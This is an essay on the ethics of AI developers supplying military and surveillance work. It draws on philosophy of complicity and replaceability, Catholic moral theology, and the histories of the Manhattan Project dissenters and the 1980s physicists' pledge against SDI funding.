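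Consequentialists, including utilitarians, judge acts only by their results, and they have several answers. One is that George is being self-indulgent, because he avoids taking part while the people exposed to the gas suffer for it. Another is that a commitment may not be worth having. Pomona College's course notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) point out that Williams tells George to consult his commitments but offers no way to judge them. A consequentialist can also count the effects of the commitment itself. If taking the job would make George stop voting, marching and arguing against chemical weapons, the world would lose decades of useful opposition, and his rival would have to be very dangerous for taking the job to still be the better choice.

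A company doesn't have integrity in quite the way George does, because its board can quickly rewrite its principles without necessarily harming anyone's sense of self. Its engineers are closer to his position, especially those who joined because the company promised to be careful, and they can resign. The company also has less of an excuse than George, since it isn't trying to feed children and hardly depends on the Pentagon's money.

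A frontier developer's refusal would also get more publicity than George's. Williams dismisses the idea that George's choice might set an example, because George is too obscure and other chemists have probably made up their minds. When a frontier developer refuses the Pentagon, the refusal makes the news and its competitors' employees read about it, so it could set an example.

### Someone else will do it

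Jonathan Glover discussed Williams's argument in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". The essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), begins with a scientist who works on chemical weapons. He wishes his country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else would do the work if he didn't. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa used the same argument. Glover observes that it would excuse almost anything, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber.

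He takes the excuse seriously all the same, because he thinks results are what matter. On the reading in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he holds that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong. Yet he thinks the scientist has probably miscounted, for these reasons:

- The scientist cares about doing useful work, and the other applicants may not. If he refuses, he can look for a more useful project, which they probably wouldn't have done.
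- Disappointed applicants merely complain about the job market. A scientist who refuses on principle makes weapons research a little less respectable among people who know him.
- He can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he takes the job and plans to work slowly, he has to lie every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

All four points apply to AI companies, especially the last. A company that signed a defence contract intending to delay the work would be committing sabotage, and its customer would be right to distrust it. A developer that takes part in order to impose restraints has to write them into the contract, where the Pentagon can reject them.

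Glover concedes that these side effects won't always be enough. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. He says the philosopher Bertrand Russell could have made a great difference by behaving unlike everyone else. Few people attract as much attention as Russell did, but the most famous AI companies do.

He also describes spirals, in which each person's choice changes how others choose. When people sell a currency, confidence falls, and more people sell. One developer's refusal might make it easier for another developer's staff to demand the same, and their success might encourage a third. Where a spiral begins and how fast it will go are hard to predict, so a company that counts on one may turn out to be the only company that refused.

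Another common reply to the scientist is "What if everyone did that?" Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, rejects it. The question seems damning if "that" means making chemical weapons, but a full description of the act is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did the same, the result would be no worse than if they all let their replacements take the jobs. The answer changes only if the replacements refuse too, which is why physicists who opposed military research have sometimes organised pledges instead of relying on private conscience.

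One part of Williams's view remains, which Glover names after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that an honest man may see lies rule the world but will not help them do so. Glover admires people who live this way, but he warns against confusing a good character with a good decision. To illustrate this, he retells a story from Dostoevsky in which a wicked old woman is being pulled out of a lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off because it is *her* onion, and it breaks. A developer that cares more about its clean record than about what happens after it leaves may be making a similar mistake.

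### A share too small to notice

Suppliers also defend themselves by saying their part is tiny. An intelligence agency that watches a whole population needs phone records, storage, translation software, a model to summarise what it collects, and analysts to read the summaries. Each supplier can say the surveillance would have been much the same without its contribution.

Glover answers with a story about bandits. A hundred of them raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl, which holds a hundred beans. A week later some of them feel guilty, so they change their method, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers still lose their whole lunch, but each bandit believes he has hurt no one, since nobody can notice the loss of one bean. Glover concludes that a person whose act adds to a shared harm is responsible for a fraction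 of it, even if that fraction is too small for any victim to feel.

Derek Parfit later gave a grimmer version of the case, recounted in the New Statesman (2025), in which a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the electric current to a thousand victims. No single torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, but together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, whatever its own effect.

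Kagan (2011) asks whether someone who cares only about results can say this. His solution relies on probability. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25th sale. Most customers change nothing, but each has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that some shared harms have no such trigger.

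These arguments work against "our part is tiny" but not against "someone else will do our part". If a bandit stays at home and his cousin takes his place, the villagers lose just as many beans. To judge that excuse by its results, a company needs to know how likely another company is to take the contract and how much harm that company would do.

### Replaceability as a calculation

Four quantities are enough for a first attempt. Let *H* be the harm the work would do if the company supplied it without conditions, and let *r* be the share of *H* that the company's conditions would prevent. Let *p* be the chance that another supplier steps in if the company refuses, and let *s* be the share of *H* that this supplier would cause.

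If the company signs, the expected harm is (1 − *r*) × *H*. If it refuses, the expected harm is *p* × *s* × *H*. On outcomes alone, refusal is therefore better when

*p* × *s* < 1 − *r*.

Suppose a substitute is 95% likely and would cause 90% of the harm, perhaps because its model is slightly worse at the job. Refusal then leaves an expected 85.5% of the harm (*p* × *s* = 0.855), so signing is better only if the company's conditions would prevent more than 14.5% of it. If they would prevent 10%, signing leaves 90% and refusal is better, but if they would prevent 20%, signing leaves 80% and is better. The numbers in the table are illustrative, with *H* set at 100.

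| Situation | *p* | *s* | *r* | Harm if it signs | Harm if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak conditions | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 | 85.5 |
| Stronger conditions | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 80 | 85.5 |
| Few companies can do the work | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 80 | 45 |
| The substitute is more zealous | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90 | 114 |

George's case is in the last row because his rival would do more harm than he would. A company that believes only it and one other can build AGI is in the third row, and it should refuse unless the conditions it sets would prevent more than 55% of the harm. In the first two rows, the choice hardly changes the outcome, so a small error in any estimate reverses the answer.

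The value of *r* is particularly easy to overestimate. It should count only the harm that the conditions will actually prevent after the customer has objected to them, reinterpreted them or used the model where the company can't see it. Suppose the conditions would prevent 30% of the harm if they held, and have a 50% chance of holding. Then *r* is 0.15, and signing is better by half a point out of 100. If the chance is 40%, *r* is 0.12 and refusing is better. A company also has an incentive to believe its conditions will hold, because that belief lets it take the money.

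### What the formula leaves out

Military work can also do good, but the formula counts only harm. Suppose the work brings a benefit *B*, such as an attack deterred by a strong defence, and a substitute would deliver 90% of it. With weak conditions (*r* = 0.1), refusal prevents 4.5% of the harm but gives up 14.5% of the benefit. Refusal is then better only if the harm is more than about three times the benefit. A company that thinks the harm and benefit are roughly equal should sign, even though it would have refused based on the harm alone.

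The case for refusal is stronger if replacing the company's model takes time. If a contract lasts five years and the substitute needs six months to replace the model, a tenth of the harm never happens, assuming it would have been spread evenly. In the second row of the table, this cuts the harm after a refusal from 85.5 to 77, below the 80 that follows from signing. If AGI arrives during those six months, the delay could matter far more, for better or worse.

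Open models limit how long even a joint refusal could delay the military. Anyone can download an open model's weights and run it without asking its developer. If the best open models trail the best closed ones by six months, the military would have today's capability in half a year, plus the time it takes to install and test the model, even if every closed developer refused. If the gap is three months, installation may take longer than waiting for the open model. The military would also have no supplier enforcing conditions on how it used the model.

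Such a gap measures only what a model can do in tests, and a military also needs engineers, secure computers and technical support. A joint refusal might therefore delay a working system for longer than the gap suggests. If closed models keep improving, the gap never closes, and the refusing companies would always be withholding their newest work. That permanent lag could be the most important effect of refusing when a capability is dangerous only if an adversary lacks it.

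Refusal also changes what other suppliers do. If a company's departure leads its substitute to ask for limits, *s* might fall from 0.9 to 0.8, and refusal would be better even in the second row. If the government punishes the company and other suppliers drop their limits out of fear, *s* might rise to 1, and signing would be better in the first two rows. The recent histories of Google and Anthropic offer some evidence on this, though two companies are a small sample.

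Even a complete calculation would leave many people dissatisfied. Suppose a man applying to be a regime's torturer would spare one victim in twenty, and the regime is certain to hire someone otherwise just as cruel, who would spare no one, if he doesn't take the job. The formula implies that he should apply. Some people will accept that, as they accept that Jim should shoot. Those who don't must think that helping with a wrong is bad for some reason other than the difference it makes.

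### Complicity

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, offers such a reason in *Complicity* (2000). He argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint act are accountable for what the group does, because each of them has made the group's aim his own. His example is the firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned without any one of them, so each airman could say he made almost no difference. Kutz thinks that is the wrong test of whether an airman is accountable.

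On this view, a company can't escape responsibility for an unjust bombing campaign by showing that a competitor's software would have found the same targets. But Kutz's test depends on whether the company really joins in. A developer whose engineers sit with a combat command and adjust the model to its needs, as a 2026 amendment allows OpenAI's to do, shares the command's aims in a way that a seller of payroll software does not. An any-lawful-use clause is harder to classify, because the supplier agrees in advance to help with whichever lawful operations the customer chooses, without agreeing to any particular one.

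Chiara Lepora, a physician who worked in humanitarian aid, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity more broadly in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They think a person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aim, if they contribute to the wrong and know, or are in a position to know, that they are doing so. Complicity is worse, in their view, when the main wrong is worse, the contribution is more central, the helper knows more and acts more freely, or the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

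Their approach suits AI contracts because it distinguishes between kinds of work that are all called "military". Suppose an army is fighting an unjust war. A developer that helps it write travel forms contributes to the war by freeing up staff time, but only remotely. If the same developer's model ranks targets, the contribution is central, and after the first news reports the developer can't plead ignorance. On a classified network, the developer knows less about what it is helping with. That lowers its blame only if it had no way to find out, so a developer that signed away its right to know can't use this excuse.

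Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be justified. Aid agencies in the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide knew that some of the killers controlled the camps and took a share of the food, but leaving would have meant abandoning starving people. An agency could reasonably stay if it admitted that it was feeding murderers and kept asking whether the good it did still outweighed the help it gave them. A developer that stays in a military programme to keep its limits in place could make a similar case. It would need to show that the limits do some good, as an agency could by counting the people it fed.

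### Holding the ladder

Catholic moral theologians have worked on this problem for centuries, and they distinguish formal from material cooperation in wrongdoing. Formal cooperation means helping while sharing the wrongdoer's intention, which they hold is always wrong. Material cooperation means helping without sharing that intention. They hold that it may be permissible, depending on how closely the help is tied to the wrong, how serious the wrong is, and whether the helper has a good enough reason.

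Their best-known case is a servant whose master wants to climb through a window to rape a woman. The servant doesn't want the crime to happen, but he holds the ladder because he is afraid of his master. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that fear of serious loss would clear such a servant of mortal sin. Theologians have disagreed since then about what reason, if any, could be strong enough to excuse him. Most allow that a servant who only saddles the horse, as he does every morning, is easier to excuse.

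A developer that sells the Pentagon an email assistant contributes only remotely to any unjust strike. If its model picks targets for a strike that the developer believes to be unjust, the developer contributes directly, even if it deplores the strike. Replaceability matters modestly on this view. A helper whom the wrongdoer could easily replace needs a less weighty reason for helping than one whose help is indispensable, but he still needs a reason, and the fact that someone else would have done it doesn't count as one.

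The scheme has a weakness when applied to companies, which can easily disclaim an intention and say they regret any misuse. Usage limits are better evidence. A supplier that forbids mass surveillance, and loses money to keep that rule, has given some proof that it doesn't share the aim.

### The theologians' brief

In March 2026, fourteen scholars filing as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) supported Anthropic's appeal against the Pentagon. They write for themselves, not for the Church, and some have doubts about the AI industry, including Anthropic. They support both limits Anthropic wanted in its contract, and argue against using AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

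They begin their argument about surveillance with human dignity. A government that treats private conversations as raw data damages the relationships those conversations serve. They add the principle of subsidiarity, the Catholic teaching that the smallest competent body should handle a decision. Mass surveillance violates this principle by giving a remote authority power over people whose lives it doesn't know. They grant that privacy isn't an absolute right.

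The theologians' argument from dignity supports a broader limit than Anthropic's exclusion, which protects only people in the United States. A foreigner's conversations serve his friendships just as much, so anyone who takes the argument seriously has to ask why a supplier may help to watch a whole population abroad. Subsidiarity doesn't remove the difficulty, since a foreign intelligence service is even more remote from the people it watches than a domestic one.

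On weapons, the theologians rely on the rules for fighting a just war, under which a human being has to judge whether an attack is proportionate to its military goal and whether the people in danger are combatants. They write that these judgments are "prudential—not mere pattern matching", so a weapon that chooses its own targets can never satisfy the rules, even if it makes no mistakes. Anthropic made the milder objection that its models aren't reliable enough yet. The theologians agree, and contrast the Pentagon's demand with the standard at Waymo, which expects its self-driving cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers.

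Older weapons raise a problem for this strong claim. A commander who fires a homing missile into open sea where he knows there are only warships has made a judgment, even though the missile selects the ship. If that judgment is enough to pass the theologians' test, some autonomous weapons might pass it too, when their targets and area are narrow enough. Otherwise, the theologians' argument rules out weapons that navies have used for decades. The argument is most persuasive for weapons used in a crowded city, where conditions change after the commander has decided.

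The brief doesn't use the distinction between formal and material cooperation. Charles Camosy, one of its signatories, comes closer to it in Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*. He says producers keep a moral relationship with their product after they sell it. His example is a Catholic hospital that dispenses contraceptive pills for medical reasons. It must make sure patients use them for those reasons, and should refuse a federal contract that requires it to prescribe them as birth control. When critics ask why a corporation should have a conscience, he replies that the people who lead and staff it have one, and that they understand the technology best.

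Readers who reject Catholic teaching on contraception may find that analogy unhelpful, and it shows a difficulty with Camosy's principle, which is that suppliers disagree about what is wrong. If each may impose its convictions on the state, one company might forbid autonomous weapons while another forbids aid to a country it dislikes. Camosy could answer that the state is free to buy from someone else, which is true as long as another supplier exists.

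The appeals court allowed the brief in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court's September ruling held only that the secretary had stayed within the supply chain statute and the Constitution. That ruling doesn't settle whether Anthropic was morally right. The theologians don't ask developers to refuse all military work, and Anthropic was willing to permit every other lawful use.

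### Forge's case against weapons research

John Forge, an Australian philosopher of science, does want scientists to refuse weapons work. In *Designed to Kill* (2012) he argues roughly as follows.

1. A weapon is a means of harming people, whatever else its owners do with it. Even deterrence works only because the weapon can do harm.
2. Giving others the means to harm is wrong unless one can justify it.
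3. The only adequate justification is that the weapon will prevent worse harm, as it might in a just defence.
4. A weapons designer produces a design as well as an object, and the design can outlast the war, the government and the designer.
5. The designer can't know who will use it later or for what, so he can't supply the justification.

The Kalashnikov rifle fits this pattern. Mikhail Kalashnikov had a just cause, arming Soviet soldiers after the German invasion, but dictators' police and child soldiers around the world later used his rifle.

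Critics can attack the fourth and fifth steps. If nobody may design a weapon without knowing all its future uses, nobody may ever design one, and states that ignore the rule will have better weapons than states that obey it. Every useful invention also has unknown future uses. Forge replies to this last point in his first step, where he argues that a weapon exists to do harm, whereas a tractor factory that later makes tanks began with a different purpose.

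That reply makes his argument weaker for a frontier model than for a rifle. Claude and ChatGPT weren't built to hurt people, and most of their users want help with everyday tasks such as writing an email. But a developer that trains a special version to guide drones has clearly done weapons research. An ordinary model used inside a targeting system falls between these cases, because it was designed for any task, including targeting.

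Software also changes the problem of lasting designs. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but Kalashnikov could never withdraw his rifle. Once the weights are on a classified network, the company may have no more control than he had, and thieves or a later government can copy them perfectly at almost no cost. If the model is close to AGI, it may later be used in ways that nobody involved has imagined. Forge's worry about future uses is therefore stronger for people who expect AGI soon, if they hand over the weights.

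### Defending people

The just-war tradition holds that a state may fight to protect people from serious aggression if it has legitimate authority, has tried other means and doesn't cause harm out of proportion to what it prevents. If soldiers may do this, it is hard to see why engineers may never help them. A country under invasion needs radar, ammunition and, increasingly, software. When every supplier with scruples refuses, the country's soldiers fight with worse equipment and more of its civilians die.

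This is the argument in premises D1 to D4, and it explains why total refusal is harder to defend than its defenders sometimes admit. A pacifist can accept the consequences. Someone who thinks Ukraine was right to defend itself in 2022 has to explain why it was right for others to make the weapons but would be wrong for an AI developer to do so. They could answer that AI developers specialize in something more dangerous, but that is an objection to AI in weapons, not to military work in general, and it allows the company to supply logistics and medicine.

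Under the stronger version of D4, supplying the government is a duty. People generally have a duty to rescue others when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice, and a company that alone could stop a missile attack would struggle to justify refusing. But being replaceable weakens this duty, just as it weakens the case for refusing. If eight other companies can supply the same defence, no particular company has to. A developer is therefore inconsistent if it tells employees that refusing is pointless because others would take its place, while telling the public that it must serve because the country can't do without it.

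The just war tradition also limits what a supplier may help with. Soldiers in a just war must still avoid attacking civilians and using excessive force. A company that accepts the case for defence therefore has a reason to care how its customer fights, and the law may not cover all of the company's concerns. D5, the premise that elected governments should decide such matters, needs a separate argument.

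Suppliers might claim the excuse that Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gives ordinary soldiers. Walzer doesn't blame soldiers for the injustice of the war they fight in, because they are young, poorly informed and under orders. He holds their political leaders responsible instead. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), rejects this excuse even for soldiers. He thinks people who kill for an unjust cause do wrong, although they may deserve some leniency. A frontier developer has less claim to leniency than a conscript. It has lawyers and time to think, and its leaders don't risk execution for refusing, though the government can make refusal expensive.

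### Judging wars that haven't started

A soldier can at least judge the war he is fighting, but a supplier who signs a five-year agreement has to judge wars that haven't started, under a president who may not yet be in office.

A developer can't predict what a government customer will do, but it has some evidence from the government's past wars, the strength of its courts and legislature, and whether it investigates its own crimes. A developer might reasonably trust one democracy and distrust another. This evidence grows weaker with time, because institutions can decay within the life of a contract, and a sufficiently powerful AI might speed up the decay.

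The type of product also helps in judging a contract. A system that shoots down incoming missiles is useful mainly to people under attack, although it can also shelter an aggressor from retaliation. A model that finds flaws in software can be used to protect a hospital's computers or to disable them. General models are the hardest to judge this way because they can do almost anything, which is why their makers sell them.

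A company could instead keep the right to leave, and decide about each war when it comes. McMahan wants soldiers to have the same freedom to refuse once they see that their cause is unjust. The military has a serious objection, which is that commanders train with a system, plan around it and stop maintaining the alternatives. If its maker can withdraw it in the first week of a war, they can't rely on it in any war, including a just one. An agreement would meet part of this objection if it let the supplier refuse to provide new versions or support new uses, but kept installed systems running until the fighting ended. The supplier would then have to keep serving for a while in a war it believes is wrong.

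## Physicists who refused: the atomic bomb and missile defence

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 they had little reason to fear this, yet nearly all of them kept working on the bomb. Forty years later, thousands of American physicists and other scientists pledged to take no money from a missile defence programme that they thought would fail. The bomb is the closer precedent for AGI, but the pledge is a more useful example of refusing as a group.

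### Szilard starts the work and tries to restrain it

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, helped start the American atomic bomb project. According to *The Atomic Bomb*, a page for history teachers, he wrote most of the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that such a weapon was possible and that Germany might be working on one. During the war Szilard worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that produced the bomb, at its Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago.

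Germany surrendered in May 1945, before any bomb was ready, but officials in Washington planned to use it on Japan. On 2 June, Arthur Compton briefed the Chicago staff on a government advisory committee's conclusions (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). Within nine days, a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, had written a reply. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on anyone.

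The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945) also warned that America could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, and that an arms race was certain without international control. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so the forecast was about right. Franck took the report to Washington, but the advisory committee met again on 21 June 1945 and still saw no alternative to using the bomb.

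Szilard then tried to reach President Harry Truman with a petition, which he finished on 3 July. It called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities", as Mitchell recounts in *The First Nuclear Protest*, and asked Truman not to use them in the current phase of the war. This version, now online as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, got 59 signatures in Chicago. Szilard weakened it to win more support. The final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), accepted that America might use the bomb if it had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Szilard and 69 others signed it, about ten more people than had signed the first version.

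He also sent the first version to colleagues at other sites. In *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he pointed out that people everywhere condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest Nazi crimes, and argued that the bomb's makers would have far less excuse for silence. On the same day General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote to ask Winston Churchill's science adviser how to combat Szilard and his allies. Neither Truman nor his secretary of war saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which hosts the text as *Szilard Petition*.

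### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, had joined the project for a reason that would sound familiar at an AI company today. He never wanted anyone to drop the bomb, but he had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using one was to have one too and threaten to retaliate, as he recalled in a passage that Miller (2005) quotes in *leaving manhatten project*.

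Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, early in 1944. In an interview in the National Security Archive, he said he realised at once that his fear of a German bomb was groundless, because the work demanded an enormous effort even from the Americans, whose resources the war had hardly touched. In March he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were losing thousands of men a day. The remark shocked him, but according to The New York Review of Books it was not what finally made him leave. He asked to go only towards the end of the year, most of a year after he had first judged his fear groundless, when it became evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project.

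Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary published in *Science*, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", gives the reasons he heard from those who stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the moral question until peace came. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

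Victor Weisskopf, who stayed on the bomb project, recalled that he and some colleagues had secretly hoped the bomb would prove impossible, but their misgivings faded as they became absorbed in the daily work. He later wrote that he had never thought of quitting, according to *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, a history dissertation (Bridger, 2011). A 2001 article in Physics Today also attributes much of the decision to continue to inertia.

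Rotblat's colleagues never learned why he left, so his departure could not influence them. When he asked to go, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, and produced a thick file as evidence. Rotblat showed that agents had invented conversations in the file, and the chief admitted it was worthless but still made him promise to tell no one why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and the project tested a bomb less than seven months later.

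His case is poor evidence for premise A4, that a refusal has little effect as an example, because hardly anyone knew about his refusal until he explained it in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). A developer that turned down a classified contract might be in a similar position if the negotiations were also secret.

### What insiders could change

According to Bridger, the scientists who organised politically around the bomb wanted a demonstration instead of an attack, information shared with the Allies, and international civilian control of nuclear energy after the war. She finds some success only with civilian control, when Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission put American civilians in charge, but no international body ever took control.

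One reason for the difference is that before Hiroshima the scientists could address only a few officials, and only through a general who wanted to silence them. Afterwards they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lobbied politicians and appealed to the public. Politicians suddenly needed people who could explain the atom. AI companies that advise the Pentagon under secret contracts are in some ways in the same position as the scientists in June 1945, although they can still speak to the press about everything else.

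The later record of insiders is better but mixed. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower brought leading physicists into the White House as advisers. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, played a key part in the ratification of the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Another, George Kistiakowsky, helped to design an electronic barrier against infiltration from the north during the Vietnam War because he believed that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had promised to use it to wind the war down. The military used the research to escalate the war instead, and Kistiakowsky resigned.

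Richard Garwin kept his government post but began to oppose a planned missile shield in public. In 1968, he and Hans Bethe argued in *Scientific American* that cheap decoys could overwhelm it, and he then lobbied senators against it. All four former chief science advisers testified against it in 1970. Bridger credits the scientists' unity and technical arguments with turning Congress against the system and preparing the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. President Nixon abolished the advisory committee in 1973, partly out of frustration with Garwin.

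These cases give some support to premise A3, that a supplier who leaves loses its influence, because Garwin and Wiesner had an audience that Rotblat never had. But Garwin was most effective when he was prepared to lose his place, and an AI company that depends on its next contract may be less willing to criticise the Pentagon in public.

### Wiener's refusal

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had worked on military problems during the war. When a researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles, he refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that Hiroshima had shown how giving out scientific information could have the gravest consequences, and that scientists who worked on the bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they trusted least. He wrote that he did not expect to publish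 anything more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

Wiener knew that the company could get the paper from the government. He called his refusal a "pro forma" protest and welcomed the chance to raise the issue in public. Fenwick (1947), writing in a Trotskyist newspaper's *Pure Science* column, called the refusal honourable but of limited use. Wiener would probably have agreed, since he hoped mainly that other scientists would read the letter and decide for themselves.

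His forecast was less reliable than Franck's. He wrote that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would give Americans no protection, but militaries later built missiles that shoot down bombers and other missiles. Even an expert can easily misjudge how a new weapon will be used, and AI developers are probably no better at predicting what good or harm armies will do with their models.

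Eugene Wigner and Bethe disagreed about whether abstaining could have stopped the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that Edward Teller championed. Wigner thought someone would have invented it by 1960 even if Teller had never been born. Bethe said he would have been happy to remain ignorant. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, so even by Wigner's estimate, Teller's work could have brought the bomb forward by up to eight years.

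Universities provide a clearer case of replacement. When protests against the Vietnam War made weapons research awkward at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Harvard, Northeastern University in nearby Boston sought the contracts. In 1970 its president, Asa Knowles, told large defence contractors that his students sympathised more with business and would spare them "extremist attitudes". Northeastern greatly expanded its research contracts over the following decade. The refusals at MIT and Harvard moved some of the work to Northeastern and helped build up an institution that was keener to do it.

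### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, partly based in space. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, began as a very large research programme. In 1985 it started recruiting university scientists. MIT's president, Paul Gray, complained that the Pentagon was using research contracts to suggest that universities endorsed the project.

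Two young physicists at Cornell, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, began a campaign against SDI grants that May, according to Physics Today. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar petition at the University of Illinois, and the organisers later merged the campaigns. In the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". Their main promise was "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They explained that taking the money would lend their institution's name to the programme just when its managers wanted prestigious names to impress Congress.

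By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty at 12 of them had signed, The Harvard Crimson reported in *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Kogut told the Los Angeles Times for *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed.

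Scientists who signed the pledge to refuse SDI money risked losing other research funding. The Pentagon controlled 73% of federal research money, and Donald Hicks, one of its under secretaries, told senators that he was not keen to fund outspoken opponents of its aims, even for basic research. One Princeton professor said that refusing SDI money would probably hurt those who did it, and another said that other research money was getting tight (The Press, *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, 1985). Professors who signed still kept their salaries, but scientists at government and industrial laboratories had little say over who funded them, and for some the pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. Their petition asked Congress to limit SDI, without promising to refuse anything.

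The signers went further than physicists in general, since their pledge covered research that most physicists favoured. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. The members thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%.

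Jack Ruina also had deep concerns about SDI, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues to refuse its funding. Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that the funding was already political, and that scientists should be free to resist it and to tell others so. Cornell had by then adopted a compromise that let its researchers apply for SDI funding if they stated in writing that the university allowed no classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity.

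### What the pledge achieved

The pledge did not leave SDI short of staff. James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, told the Los Angeles Times that it would have no impact whatsoever, because most of the signers worked in irrelevant fields. He had an interest in saying so, but in the first months of 1986 his office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and could fund only 10% of them. If every proposal was good enough, the office could have lost 2,700 of them and still awarded every grant. Gronlund herself conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

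Quality is harder to judge, since the best physicists may have been among those who stayed away. One insider's departure could also matter more than many outsiders' signatures. The Scientist's *So They Say* reported that Peter Hagelstein, who designed the X-ray laser that inspired SDI, left the Livermore weapons laboratory.

The organisers had mainly hoped to influence Congress, which cut the programme's 1987 budget request by 27%, from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. In *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, Scribner attributes the loss of support to sober technical studies and to anger over the administration's reinterpretation of the 1972 treaty. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut says the scientists' campaign convinced many members of Congress. Both may be right, and no one can separate the effect of the pledge from that of the studies, because many of the same people were behind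 them.

Historians make modest claims about the boycott. Bridger considers the number of scientists who spoke out unprecedented, and contrasts it with the long arguments over Vietnam, when professional societies had fought to stay neutral. She adds that thousands of other scientists and engineers took the contracts. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, describes it as both challenging military research at universities and fitting within existing institutions. No administration deployed the shield Reagan had described, but technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War would probably have prevented its deployment even without the boycott.

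### Refusing together

APS's *Interface with the Public* points out that anyone who only wanted to avoid SDI money could have done so quietly. Those who signed publicly also showed Congress what physicists thought and let other physicists know they would not be alone.

That assurance matters because a refusal is often more effective when others refuse too. Suppose eight companies could supply the Pentagon with a model, and it needs only one supplier. If each company independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all eight refuse is about 43% (0.9⁸). For that chance to reach 90%, each company would have to be almost 99% likely to refuse.

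Suppose refusing would cost one of the eight companies $100 million, and it would pay up to $300 million for an outcome in which nobody supplies the model. If it thinks each of the other seven is 90% likely to refuse, the chance that they all do is about 0.48. Refusing is then worth 0.48 × $300 million, or $144 million, so it should refuse. If it thinks each is only 80% likely to refuse, the chance falls to 0.21 and the value to $63 million, so it should sign. All eight companies could therefore want nobody to supply the model and still sign, because each doubts that the others will refuse.

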